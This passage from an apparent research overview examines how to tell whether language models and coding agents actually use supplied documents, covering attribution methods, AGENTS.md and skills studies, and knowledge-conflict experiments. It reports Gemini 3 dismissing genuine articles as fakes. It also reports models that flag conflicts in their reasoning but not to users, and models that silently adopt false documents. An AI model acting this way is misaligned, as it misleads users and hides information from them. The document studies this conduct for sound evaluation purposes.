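| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1% | 81.2% | 74.9% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 81.7% | 74.9% | 89% |

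Gemma 3 12B has the highest share in this table but the lowest accuracy, so a high share is not a reason to pick a model. It recovered nearly all of a small gain, since even the exact pages raised its accuracy to only 39 percent.

Sourati and colleagues used annotators' labels of the necessary pages to separate the 886 questions for which the search found all of those pages from the 153 for which it missed at least one. They left out charts, which came as single-page documents. Compared with receiving only the necessary pages, the two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower when the search found all of those pages and 35 to 39 points lower when it missed any, so someone using these models would gain most from a better search.

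The two Gemini models had a different problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 even when the search found every necessary page and at most two of the three pages were unnecessary. In 87 percent of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. Neither retrieval recall, which was perfect in these cases, nor a check of the cited page would have revealed the problem.

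The extra pages are the most likely cause of the loss. Sourati and colleagues used the same prompt and image resolution in both conditions, and the loss disappeared on the single-page charts, where both conditions supply the same page. Both Gemini models date from 2025, and the much smaller losses of the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra suggest that a few irrelevant pages affect current models less.

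The recovered share can't reveal a failure that also occurs with oracle evidence. Many VELD-QA questions depend on tables, which models often misread even when given the right page. When Sourati and colleagues added a typed copy of the tables to the necessary pages, accuracy on table questions rose by 13.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the typed copy, those errors lower S_oracle, which the formula uses as the best score the model could reach.

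### Removing one passage at a time

To find which passage an answer depends on, an evaluator can remove the passages one at a time, a method known as leave-one-out. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of passage *i* as

score(i) = log P(R | Q, C) − log P(R | Q, C without i)

where *R* is the original answer, *Q* the question and *C* the context. The model doesn't write a new answer. The software calculates how probable the original answer would be without the passage. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.10, the score is ln(0.80 / 0.10), or about 2.1. If it stays the same, the score is zero.

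Removing one passage at a time takes one pass through the model for each passage and one more for the full context, so 200 passages need 201 passes. Liu and colleagues' software reuses the computation for the text before the removed passage, which saves about half the work. It can also remove whole paragraphs first and then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered, or use a smaller model from the same family for the scoring. Combining these shortcuts can make the method more than 300 times faster, but makes it somewhat less accurate.

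Leave-one-out scores require the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, and Abbas and colleagues note that closed frontier models don't expose the ones needed. With such a model, the evaluator has to remove one passage at a time, generate new answers, and compare them with the original. With 20 passages and five runs for each, checking one answer requires generating 100 more.

Removing one passage at a time fails when passages repeat each other. Suppose two passages in a returns policy both give a 45-day limit. The model answers "45 days" with probability 0.90 if it has at least one of them, and 0.05 if it has neither. Removing either passage alone leaves the probability at 0.90, so each scores zero. Removing both gives a score of ln(0.90 / 0.05), or about 2.9. An evaluator who looked only at the separate scores would wrongly conclude that the answer didn't depend on the policy.

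Repetition also undermines the shortcut of testing paragraphs first, which assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. In the example, the two passages score 2.9 together, but their separate scores add up to zero. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between paragraph scores and summed sentence scores on HotpotQA, but a company's files probably contain more repetition, such as old drafts and copied clauses.

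One remedy is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. *MaxShapley* (2025) describes it as the average amount a source adds when the sources arrive in random order. In the returns example, whichever passage arrives first adds 2.9 and the other adds nothing, so each gets about 1.45. An exact calculation must cover every combination of passages, and 20 passages have more than a million combinations. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) estimates the values from random samples instead. It also includes a worked example in which leave-one-out fails because of repetition.

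An addition that takes less work is to keep only the suspected passages, which tests whether they are sufficient for the answer. Removing them tests whether they are necessary. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, ran both tests on the passages that several scoring methods ranked highest. With Llama 3 8B, one method's top two passages recovered 59 percent of the context's benefit on their own, but removing them reduced that benefit by only 19 percent. They interpret such a gap to mean that the remaining passages supply the same information.

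The model's memory can act as another copy of a passage, as with the page about *The Dark Knight*, so a page that confirms what the model already knows scores near zero. Trinh and colleagues regard this as an error in the method because the page does support the answer. However, the score correctly reflects that the model would give the same answer without the page.

Abbas and colleagues measured how well leave-one-out scores show whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. Given one claim of each kind, the scores ranked the pair correctly 54 to 67 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Removing all the passages at once did somewhat better, at 62 to 75 percent.

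## Telling an ignored document from one that was not needed

If a model scores the same with and without a document, it may have ignored the document, or it may have followed every line without needing any of them. A rough formula shows why the score alone can't separate the two:

gain ≈ k × u × s

Here *k* is the share of tasks that depend on something the model can get only from the document, *u* is the chance that the model uses the document on such a task, and *s* is the chance that it then succeeds. If *s* is 0.6, a document that the model always uses but needs for only 5 percent of tasks adds 0.05 × 1 × 0.6, or 3 percentage points, to the success rate. A document that it needs for half the tasks but uses on only one in ten of those also adds 3 points (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6). The formula leaves out some tasks where the document makes the result worse.

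Context files such as AGENTS.md are useful for studying whether an agent ignored a document or didn't need it, because the software loads them automatically and the agent can't fail to open them.

### Context files that changed the work but not the score

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, a study led from ETH Zurich, ran four coding agents with and without context files. They took 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard test built from real bug reports in popular Python projects. Those projects had no context files, so the researchers had the agents generate them. Another 138 tasks came from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had supplied their own. Each agent tried each task once per condition, and passed if its code passed all the tests. These are the success rates on the 138 tasks:

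| Agent | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini in Codex | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered it by about 2 points on the same tasks (p = 0.37) and by half a point on SWE-bench (p = 0.87). None of these changes is statistically significant, though the result for the developers' files is compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6. The developers' files also raised the cost per task by about 19 percent, and generated files raised it by 20 percent on SWE-bench and 23 percent on the other tasks.

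The traces show that the agents did not ignore the files, although the success rates alone could suggest that they had. With a file, agents ran more tests, searched and read more of the code, and made more use of each project's own tools. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. This contrast somewhat overstates the files' effect, since a project whose file mentions uv probably uses it anyway. Editing the files gives cleaner evidence. When the researchers cut the testing instructions from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost fell by 21 percent on the 138 tasks and 16 percent on SWE-bench. Both drops were significant, but success didn't change significantly on either.

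One reason the extra work didn't help may be that the files repeated what the agents could find elsewhere. Overviews of the code didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner. When the researchers deleted the projects' other documentation, generated files raised success by an average of 2.7 points across the three agents tested. That is barely larger than the 2.4-point gain from the developers' files, which may have been chance, but a gain is what one would expect if duplication was the problem.

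The traces also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.1 mini often spent steps finding and reading the context file, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its context. A log check would count each of these reads.

### Khatri's ablation

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared three conditions: no context file, the whole file in the prompt, and a set of wiki pages that the agent could open. The tasks came from three Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 and GPT-5.5 attempted 17, each three times per condition, for a total of 288 evaluated runs.

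| Agent | No file | File in the prompt | Wiki pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

The experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Khatri's own simulation suggests it would detect a true 30-point difference only 57 percent of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. Most tasks were also so easy that the agent always passed or so hard that it always failed.

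Khatri also examines near misses, where the agent's code failed between one and four tests. In one, the agent built an entire optimisation step but introduced a bug. In another, it learned the relevant rule from the code but connected the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge that a context file could supply. When both agents retried two of these tasks in all three conditions, the file never turned a failing task into a passing one.

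That conclusion seems right for the two bugs. It is less convincing for a third near miss, where the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired but instead wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice, but one sentence in the context file could have specified the right design. The repeated runs show that these files didn't help, but they don't rule out that another file could. Testing that would require a file containing exactly what the task requires, which is the oracle condition that the recovered share depends on. Neither Khatri nor Gloaguen and colleagues ran that condition.

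Khatri also found a case where a file may have changed how Claude worked without changing its score. The context file for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt with no file, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt and 1.67 times with the wiki.

This is plausible but very weak evidence. Khatri noticed the pattern after the experiment, in one agent and one project, and the comparison covers only four tasks. Claude ran the suite less often on three of them, which gives p = 0.25. The test flips the sign of each task's difference, and four tasks allow only 16 combinations, so even a drop on all four would have given a p-value of at least 2/16, or 0.125. Nearly half of the total drop came from one task. Khatri reads the falling sequence as a dose effect, but opshin's wiki was a single page with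 the same text as the context file, so the lower figure for the wiki can't be due to more information.

### Why the studies disagree

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the ETH Zurich result. When Codex recreated 124 small code changes from 10 projects, its median time was 29 percent lower with the context file than without it, and its median output was 17 percent lower. In October 2026, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, a census of 22,854 code repositories, still described the value of such files as contested.

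The studies don't contradict each other about success, because Lulla and colleagues didn't test whether the code was correct. This also weakens Khatri's suggestion that they disagree because they used tasks of different difficulty for different agents. Khatri describes the four ETH Zurich agents as Claude models, but only one of them was.

Both teams ran versions of GPT-5.2 in Codex, so their findings on effort really do conflict. Some of the conflict may come from the choice of measure. Lulla and colleagues found that the median total token count, including everything the agent read, rose by about 1 percent. They also included only changes of up to 100 lines, and only context files that described the project's structure and conventions. A good description could plausibly save time on a small fix, while instructions to test thoroughly add time to a larger one. Nobody has yet tested both kinds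 of file on both kinds of task.

### When a document adds something

In Vercel's test, by contrast, an index of documentation for interfaces that were not in the models' training data raised the pass rate from 53 to 100 percent. A document probably helps when the task requires information the model didn't learn in training.

A bug can be newer than a model's knowledge cutoff and still need only older knowledge of Python to fix, which all these models have in abundance. This may explain a result that appears to count against the point above. Gloaguen and colleagues split their 138 tasks by each model's cutoff and found that the files helped no more on the newer tasks than on the older ones. Vercel's tasks, by contrast, required knowledge of the new interfaces.

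A better test keeps the document and tasks fixed and changes the agent. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-Skills-Bench* with 98 public skills, ten tasks for each and four combinations of model and agent software. They loaded each skill by command, so none went unopened. One skill covers testing with Vitest, a tool the agent first had to install. GPT-5.4-mini in Codex installed the necessary tools in four of ten tasks without the skill and in all ten with it, and its score rose by 41 points. The other three combinations already installed the tools in nine or ten tasks without the skill, and it gave them no consistent gain. This fits the explanation well, except that GPT-5.4-mini seems to have lacked the habit of installing the tools more than any fact about them.

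Across all the skills, the average score rose only from 76.6 to 76.9 percent. Han and colleagues found a significant effect for only six of the 98, four helpful and two harmful, and chance alone would produce about five at the usual threshold. But some scores changed a lot. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to put four files in a named folder. A skill contained a template for that kind of file with a different location, and the agent certainly used the template, because it copied the location too. It passed all 16 checks without the skill and 2 with it.

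Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, report a much larger average gain from skills, 16.6 points on 87 tasks. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. They attribute these differences to how well training covers each field, but they didn't measure that coverage. They also rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so their average overstates what a typical skill would add to a typical task. Their results show that a low score without skills isn't enough to predict a benefit. Agents without skills passed 19 percent of finance tasks and 42 percent of natural science tasks, yet skills helped twice as much in natural science as in finance.

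### An assistant for midwives

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) shows what happens when the model's own knowledge varies. It describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. The assistant searches 87 clinical guidelines and gives three passages to Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. So far Ren has tested it only on benchmarks, with AI judges scoring the answers.

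The search did well on a general test, ranking third of seven methods. But on 312 clinical cases written by nurses in Kenya, the model's answers contained 33 percent of the key facts without the passages and 28 percent with them. On a second benchmark, HealthBench, the passages lowered the score by 0.01 for the small model and by 0.10 for one with 33 billion parameters. Ren argues that a large model can already answer correctly without the passages, so they mostly distract it.

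That may well be true of the large model, but the small one had the most to learn and still didn't improve. Ren attributes this mainly to its poor use of the passages, but the quality of the passages explains more of it than Ren allows. On the general test, 78 percent of the passages had useful content, whereas on the Kenyan cases only about 40 percent did, with an average relevance of 2.1 out of 6. Ren also tested the model with passages known to be relevant, but on other questions, and checked whether its answers stayed within the passages, not whether the passages improved them.

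The scores could have fallen even if the model used the passages. Ren gives the example of a pregnant patient described first as having "severe nausea" and then as having "hyperemesis gravidarum", the clinical term for the severe form. The first search found a section on treatment, and the answer named several drugs. The second found a definition and a study exercise among its three passages, and the answer recommended only "an antiemetic". The question's wording also changed, so a stricter test would swap the passages and keep the question the same. Still, passages could shape many answers and leave the average score flat or slightly lower.

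### A decision procedure

Someone who finds no difference in the score can take three further steps.

1. *Compare behaviour.* Before running anything, write down what the document should change, such as which commands the agent runs or which drugs an answer names. Count these with and without the document on the same tasks. A consistent change means that the model used the document, whatever happened to the score. Compare the scores task by task as well, since gains and losses can cancel out.
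2. *Test marker facts.* Add tasks that the model can't complete without a fact found only in the document, such as the name of a private command. This sets *k* to 1, so a failure can't mean that the document wasn't needed. If the model fails with the whole document but succeeds with the exact passage, the problem is in finding or using the passage. If it fails even with the exact passage, it can't apply the fact.
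3. *Choose ordinary tasks that the agent sometimes fails.* A document can't raise a perfect score. Select the tasks separately for each agent, because 6 of the 15 tasks that Khatri's two agents shared gave mixed results for only one of them. Then run the condition without the document again. Suppose an agent passes each of 100 tasks half the time, and the evaluator keeps the 50 or so that it failed on the first try. It will pass about 25 of them on the second try, even with a useless document. Marker-fact tasks are exempt from this selection, since the agent should always fail them without the document.

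For an unchanged score on the ordinary tasks, the results point to different explanations:

| Behaviour on ordinary tasks | Marker-fact tasks, with the document | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Fails | The model ignored the document or couldn't apply it |
| Unchanged | Passes | The model can use the document, but these tasks didn't need it |
| Changed | Passes | The model used the document, but the changes didn't affect success or cancelled out |
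| Changed | Fails | The model followed some of the document and missed or misapplied the facts |

Ignored documents and unneeded ones call for nearly opposite remedies. If the model ignores a document, the document needs to reach the model in a better way or be written more clearly. Wix's *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals*, a company blog post, reports that small corrections to its documentation, such as adding an installation step that agents kept missing, raised completion of command-line tasks from 67 to 87 percent, though the agents assessed their own work. A document that the tasks don't need can be shortened or dropped, which would have saved about a fifth of the cost in the ETH Zurich study.

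## Altering the document to see which source wins

Removing a document can't reveal its influence when the document agrees with the model's memory, so an evaluator can alter the document instead. The evaluator asks a question with no document and records the answer, then asks again with a document that gives a different answer. If the model switches to the document's answer, it used the document. If it repeats its first answer, it may have relied on its memory over the document, or it may have missed the passage. Including a marker fact, which the model could learn only from that passage, helps to separate these cases, because a model that can report it must have processed at least that part.

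Researchers call this a knowledge-conflict experiment and usually report a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = M / (M + D)

Here *M* is the number of times the model gives its earlier answer, and *D* is the number of times it gives the document's. If a model gives its earlier answer 30 times, the document's answer 50 times and something else 20 times, the ratio *M*/(*M* + *D*) is 30/80, or 37.5 percent. The ratio excludes the 20 other answers, so a low ratio doesn't guarantee that the model usually followed the document.

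### Two early results that seem to conflict

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced the answer with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When they asked the model whom the United States fought in the First World War, it still answered Germany. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write fluent passages supporting false answers, and the models they tested usually adopted those answers.

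*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a May 2026 paper by the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, reports that models kept their own answer about 47 percent of the time in the 2021 experiment but followed the document about 96 percent of the time in the 2023 one. Both experiments used models that are now old. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, a Google model with at most 11 billion parameters. In the 2023 experiment, the model that answered most accurately from memory was the original GPT-4.

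Neither figure is a general rate. Longpre and colleagues found memorisation ratios as low as 1.5 percent on questions whose answers had not appeared in the model's training set, and at least 50 percent for the largest T5 on familiar questions. The 96 percent matches ChatGPT's result on one set of questions when it received two false passages. On those questions, the other seven models kept their own answer 1.7 to 15.8 percent of the time. One small model, Vicuna-7B, kept its own answer 44.9 percent of the time on a set of true-or-false reasoning questions.

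The models' training could explain part of the gap. Longpre and colleagues had trained T5 on questions like those in the test, using retrieved passages that sometimes lacked the answer. The more often the answer was missing, the more the model later ignored altered passages. But the kind of false passage also made a large difference. Xie and colleagues gave the same models passages with swapped names and passages written from scratch, and the models mostly accepted the ones written from scratch. In a passage with swapped names, ChatGPT read that London, "USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and answered Washington D.C. The swap had left a strong clue to the original answer.

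Xie and colleagues attribute the result to the coherence of those passages, but the rewriting changed other things too. One passage names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France three times and cites an official government website, so repetition or apparent authority might have contributed.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) compared a bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens on 31 open models. Every model was more likely to give the false answer after the passage than after the bare statement, by a median of 19 percentage points. The researchers also put an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the bare statement and the question. This raised the rate of false answers from 29 to 93 percent for Pythia-2.8B, an older small model, but lowered it by up to 39 points in some newer models. Coherence probably does matter, but anyone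 who compares a short false statement with a long passage can mistake an effect of layout for one of persuasion.

### The same false sentence in three situations

Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers had also been comparing different situations. In some, the document is the only thing in front of the model. In others, it contradicts something the model has already said, or the user has specified which source to trust. The experiment used 450 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions that leans towards films, books and their makers. For each question, software picked a wrong answer of the right type and wrote a sentence stating it as fact. One sentence named David Nutter as the director of an obscure film by Gus Trikonis.

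In the sentence-only version, the prompt contained the sentence followed by the question. To commit the model to its own answer, the researcher placed that answer in the conversation as the model's earlier reply. The next message said that a new source disagreed, gave the sentence and repeated the question. A weaker version put everything in one message, which began "You said" and quoted the model's answer. In a further test on 100 of the questions, the researcher warned the model that the document might contain errors and told it to "Use your own knowledge, not the document."

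The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone | Reminded of its answer in the same message | After its own earlier reply | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
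| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The instruction had by far the largest effect. When the prompt instead told the models to answer only from the document, all five gave the false answer every time. Gemini hardly resisted the document after committing to an answer, but it mostly kept its own answer when told to, so testing only the first situation could have wrongly suggested that it was unable to resist.

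Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop after an earlier reply to the structure of the conversation, on the grounds that everything else was identical. But only the two-message version announced that a new source disagreed, and that phrase alone could have made the models more wary. Testing the announcement without the earlier reply would separate the two explanations. Until someone does, a cautious user can supply the document before the model has answered the question from memory.

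A model can depart from a document without answering from memory. DeepSeek followed the document in 53.4 percent of cases and kept its own answer in only about 21 percent. In the other 25.5 percent it gave neither answer, often because it hedged or refused.

### Which facts a model holds on to

Well-known facts were harder to override for some models. Jeripity Venkata sorted the questions into three equal groups by the Wikipedia traffic of their subjects. When the false sentence came after the model's own earlier reply, Claude accepted it for 95.3 percent of the obscure subjects and 71.7 percent of the well-known ones, and GPT-5.5 for 94.6 and 71.0 percent. Gemini showed almost no difference. The paper's discussion of safety gives 94.6 percent as the rate for well-known facts, which overstates how easily a document overrides them. When the models were given the false sentence alone, fame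 made little difference to any of them except Llama.

Whether a model follows a document may depend more on how often the fact changes than on how famous it is. Augenstein reports an experiment in which models were least likely to follow documents on facts that change over time or that people dispute, and these traits were better predictors than the fact's popularity. If that holds for current models, they are least likely to follow documents on the facts for which people most need them to.

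Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when using the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, to estimate how changeable the facts were. The two results are compatible because the edit count covered the whole entry rather than the one fact in the question, and some facts, such as who directed a finished film, don't change however often volunteers edit the entry. A test on facts that do change, such as who holds an office, would be more informative.

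### What the false-sentence experiment leaves out

The experiment used only single-sentence documents, so it can't show how a model treats a 20-page manual with one surprising line. It also doesn't test the claim that coherence explains the earlier disagreement. The evidence for that claim comes from the older papers.

Software picked the false answers at random, so some were also absurd. One sentence made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American senator Rand Paul, and another credited *Breaking Bad* to a director who died in 1954. A model may reject such sentences because the dates are impossible, even if it would readily replace its own answer with a plausible one. Leaving out all 60 questions on which Llama had rejected the lone sentence, for whatever reason, weakened the effect of fame on Llama but didn't remove it.

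Without a document, the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so many of the "conflicts" were between the document and a guess. But this doesn't explain the high rates for the leading models. When reminded of its own answer in the same message, GPT-5.5 gave the document's false answer about 98 percent of the time, whether its own answer had been right or wrong.

The scoring used string matching and ignored name parts shorter than six characters, so a reply of just "Nolan" might have counted as neither answer. String matching can also misclassify a reply that mentions the document's answer to reject it.

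### Real documents

With artificial conflicts, the evaluator knows exactly what changed, but the results may not predict how a model handles text from a real search. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset called DRUID to test this. It pairs 1,329 claims from fact-checking websites with passages about them, mostly from Google and Bing searches, for 5,490 pairs in total. Human annotators marked whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient to decide.

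The researchers asked two models to judge each claim as true, false or neither, first without the passage and then with it. Instead of counting switched answers, they measured how far the passage moved the probability of each verdict, as a share of how far it could have moved. For a verdict *t*, with probability *p* before the passage and *q* after it, the change is

Δ(t) = (q − p) / (1 − p) if the probability rose, and (q − p) / p if it fell

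The score is the average of the three changes, after reversing the sign for the two verdicts that the passage doesn't favour. Suppose a passage refutes a claim, and the probability of "false" rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while "true" falls from 0.7 to 0.35 and "neither" from 0.1 to 0.05. As fractions of the largest possible rise or fall, the changes are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the score is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.5. A negative score means the passage pushed the model away from the verdict that the passage supported.

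Refuting passages often produced negative scores on two artificial datasets but rarely did on DRUID, so the artificial tests had exaggerated how much the models resist contrary evidence. They had also exaggerated how readily the models follow a passage, since supporting passages moved the models less on DRUID. One reason is that DRUID uses real search results. Half of its passages took no clear position or didn't contain enough to settle the claim, whereas researchers who write their own passages make sure that each one gives an answer.

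The DRUID data suggest that conflicts between a model's memory and a document are less common in retrieved text than in artificial sets. Augenstein, who worked on DRUID, calls them rare, which seems too strong. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58 percent of the supporting passages in DRUID contradicted the verdict the model gave without a passage, compared with 97 percent of supporting passages in one artificial set and 71 percent of refuting passages in the other. Conflicts are less common across DRUID as a whole because so many passages take no side. Many of the remaining conflicts may have little to do with memory, since a small model must give a verdict even when a claim was absent from its training data.

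No single feature of a passage, such as its length or its overlap with the claim, was a good predictor of whether the models would use it. Passages that refuted the claim had more effect when they came from fact-checking sites, perhaps because those passages are direct and give several arguments. Hagström and colleagues tested only Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, which are both small and old, so these effects may differ in size in current models. But the mismatch between artificial and retrieved text doesn't depend on the model, and it is a good reason to run conflict tests on altered copies of the documents that a system will use.

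### Gemini 3 and the date

A widely shared episode from November 2025 seems to show a model rejecting genuine documents. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. According to his account, which *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes, the model rejected the date. When he gave it articles, images and search results, it replied that they were AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways". He then realised that he had left the Google Search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched and accepted the date. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes its apology, which included "My internal clock was wrong."

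This is one user's report of one conversation. News stories such as Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) repeat it, so they don't add independent evidence. Karpathy also thought he might have had an earlier version of the model with an outdated system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). If those instructions gave an old date, the model was choosing between two supplied texts, so the episode reveals less about its memory than it appears to.

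Other users reported similar behaviour after the release. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user describes asking Gemini 3 in February 2026, with search on, who led the US Department of War. The model answered correctly, evidently from the search results, even though its visible reasoning treated them as signs of an "alternate reality or satire". The same user found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end. Karpathy's model may likewise have accepted the date less fully than its apology suggested.

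Some caution about the pasted evidence was reasonable, because a user can fake a screenshot more easily than the results of a search the model runs itself. But the model should not have doubted the date, since the date should normally be later than anything in its training data.

The episode also contrasts with the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepted nearly every false sentence about films and books. The models are different, but the contrast suggests that a single score for how readily any model accepts what documents say could be misleading, because the same model might accept any claim about an obscure director and very few about the present.

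### When following the document is the mistake

A model that follows any document will repeat false ones. With no document, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 52 percent of Jeripity Venkata's questions correctly. After reading one false sentence, it got nearly all of them wrong. This result would be near-perfect in a test of whether models use documents, but a serious failure in a test of whether they resist misinformation.

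Plausible falsehoods mislead models more than obvious ones. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) compares several sets of conflicting documents, and models accepted openly counterfactual ones least often. A set on psychology misled them most, and they pointed out the conflict least often there. GPT and Claude kept their own answers more often than the other models, while Gemini behaved more like the open models. The most common failure was "silent adoption", in which the model follows the document without noting any conflict. In "flagged adoption", it notes the conflict but follows the document anyway. Gemini and two open models noted conflicts much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, so someone reading only the explanation would miss many of the warnings.

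Documents also go out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) studies outdated pages that override a model's correct answers. This is more likely when a company moves to a newer model without updating its files, because the new model's training data may include changes made since the files were written.

Retrieving more pages doesn't reliably stop a model from keeping its own answer. Xie and colleagues gave models one passage that matched their own answer and another that contradicted it. GPT-4 kept its answer 65 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when it was given two passages that both contradicted it. Even with two passages contradicting its answer and one supporting it, it kept the answer half the time. If a search returns an old page and a new one, a model that learned the old answer may therefore follow the old page because it matches. The order of the passages also mattered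 for Llama2-7B, which kept its answer 33 percent of the time when the matching passage came first and 83 percent when it came last. Order barely affected GPT-4.

A model is right to resist a document when it has better grounds for its answer than the document provides. The clearest case is a document that makes no sense. Longpre and colleagues deliberately wrote some of these, including a passage in which the United Nations guards the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter, and acknowledged that a model may have good reason to doubt them. Resisting is also right when a fact is settled and widely documented and the only evidence against it is an anonymous web page. But the model should give way to a reliable document about something that happened after its training, or to one from an organisation that decides the matter, such as a shop's page on its own refund period. If the user asks what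 a document states, the model should report that even if it is false, ideally with a warning.

### Testing for judgement

A test made up entirely of false documents rewards stubbornness, and one made up entirely of true documents rewards obedience. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) proposes a measure called situated faithfulness, which combines them:

situated faithfulness = (A_true + A_false) / 2

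A_true is the model's accuracy when the document is correct, and A_false is its accuracy when the document is wrong. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of the questions from memory. If it reads perfectly and always follows the document, its score, the average of the two, is (100 + 0) / 2, or 50. If it ignores every document, it scores (60 + 60) / 2, or 60. Its highest possible score is 80, which it gets by following every correct document and answering from memory when the document is wrong.

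The obedient model loses to the one that never reads because the formula treats false documents as being as common as true ones. In most collections they are much rarer. If *f* is the share of documents that are wrong, the expected accuracy is

(1 − f) × A_true + f × A_false

If 5 percent of documents are wrong, a model that always follows them is right 95 percent of the time, one that always ignores them 60 percent, and an ideal one 98 percent. The ideal model is only three points more accurate on average than the one that always follows the documents, but the errors it avoids could include the most harmful ones. Evaluators should publish accuracy separately for correct and incorrect documents, so that readers can weight the two figures by the error rate of their own documents.

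The true and false documents must also differ in some way the model can detect, such as their date, source or internal consistency. Otherwise the model can only choose at random or rely on its confidence in its own answer. The next table gives four invented items for a model whose training ended before the 2026 men's football World Cup. Fouilhé and colleagues mention that Spain beat Argentina, the 2022 champions, in that tournament.

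| Question | Supplied document | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who are the world champions? | A dated news report that Spain has won the 2026 final | Spain |
| Who won in 2022? | An undated post that names France | Argentina, noting that the post disagrees |
| Who were the champions at the start of 2024? | A 2019 article that calls France the champions | Argentina |
| According to this post, who won in 2022? | The undated post again | France, ideally with a correction |

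A model that always follows the document gets the items on 2026 and the post's contents right, while a model that never follows it gets only the other two right. To get all four right, a model has to take into account dates, sources and what the user asked.

Before using such items, the evaluator has to check whether the model can answer them from memory. *FutureBench* (2026) has 1,827 questions about events up to April 2024 and 1,802 about events from November 2024 to April 2026. Its design includes testing each question without a passage, because a model can't answer every question about events before its cutoff. Without this check, a model that has no remembered answer may appear to follow the document instead of its memory. The smaller Pythia models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested almost never gave a remembered author when a sentence named the wrong one, but they couldn't name the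 right author without the sentence either.

Xie and colleagues also checked how firm each answer was. They showed each model its own supporting passage, asked again, and dropped the questions on which the model changed its answer. This removed between 2 and 17 percent of the PopQA questions, depending on the model.

The test also needs a control edit that doesn't make the passage false, to measure how much of the change in answers comes from disturbing the text or from strict scoring. When Longpre and colleagues replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", T5 gave an answer that matched neither name at least 15 percent of the time. In a sample of these answers, 40 percent were based on the original answer and counted as mismatches only because the scoring required an exact match.

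An evaluator should test more than one wording of the question. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B's reliance on memory differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question about a country's capital and an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". That difference is larger than any in Jeripity Venkata's table. Few users write prompts like the unfinished sentence, so the evaluator should take the wordings from real requests and report the spread of results as well as the average.

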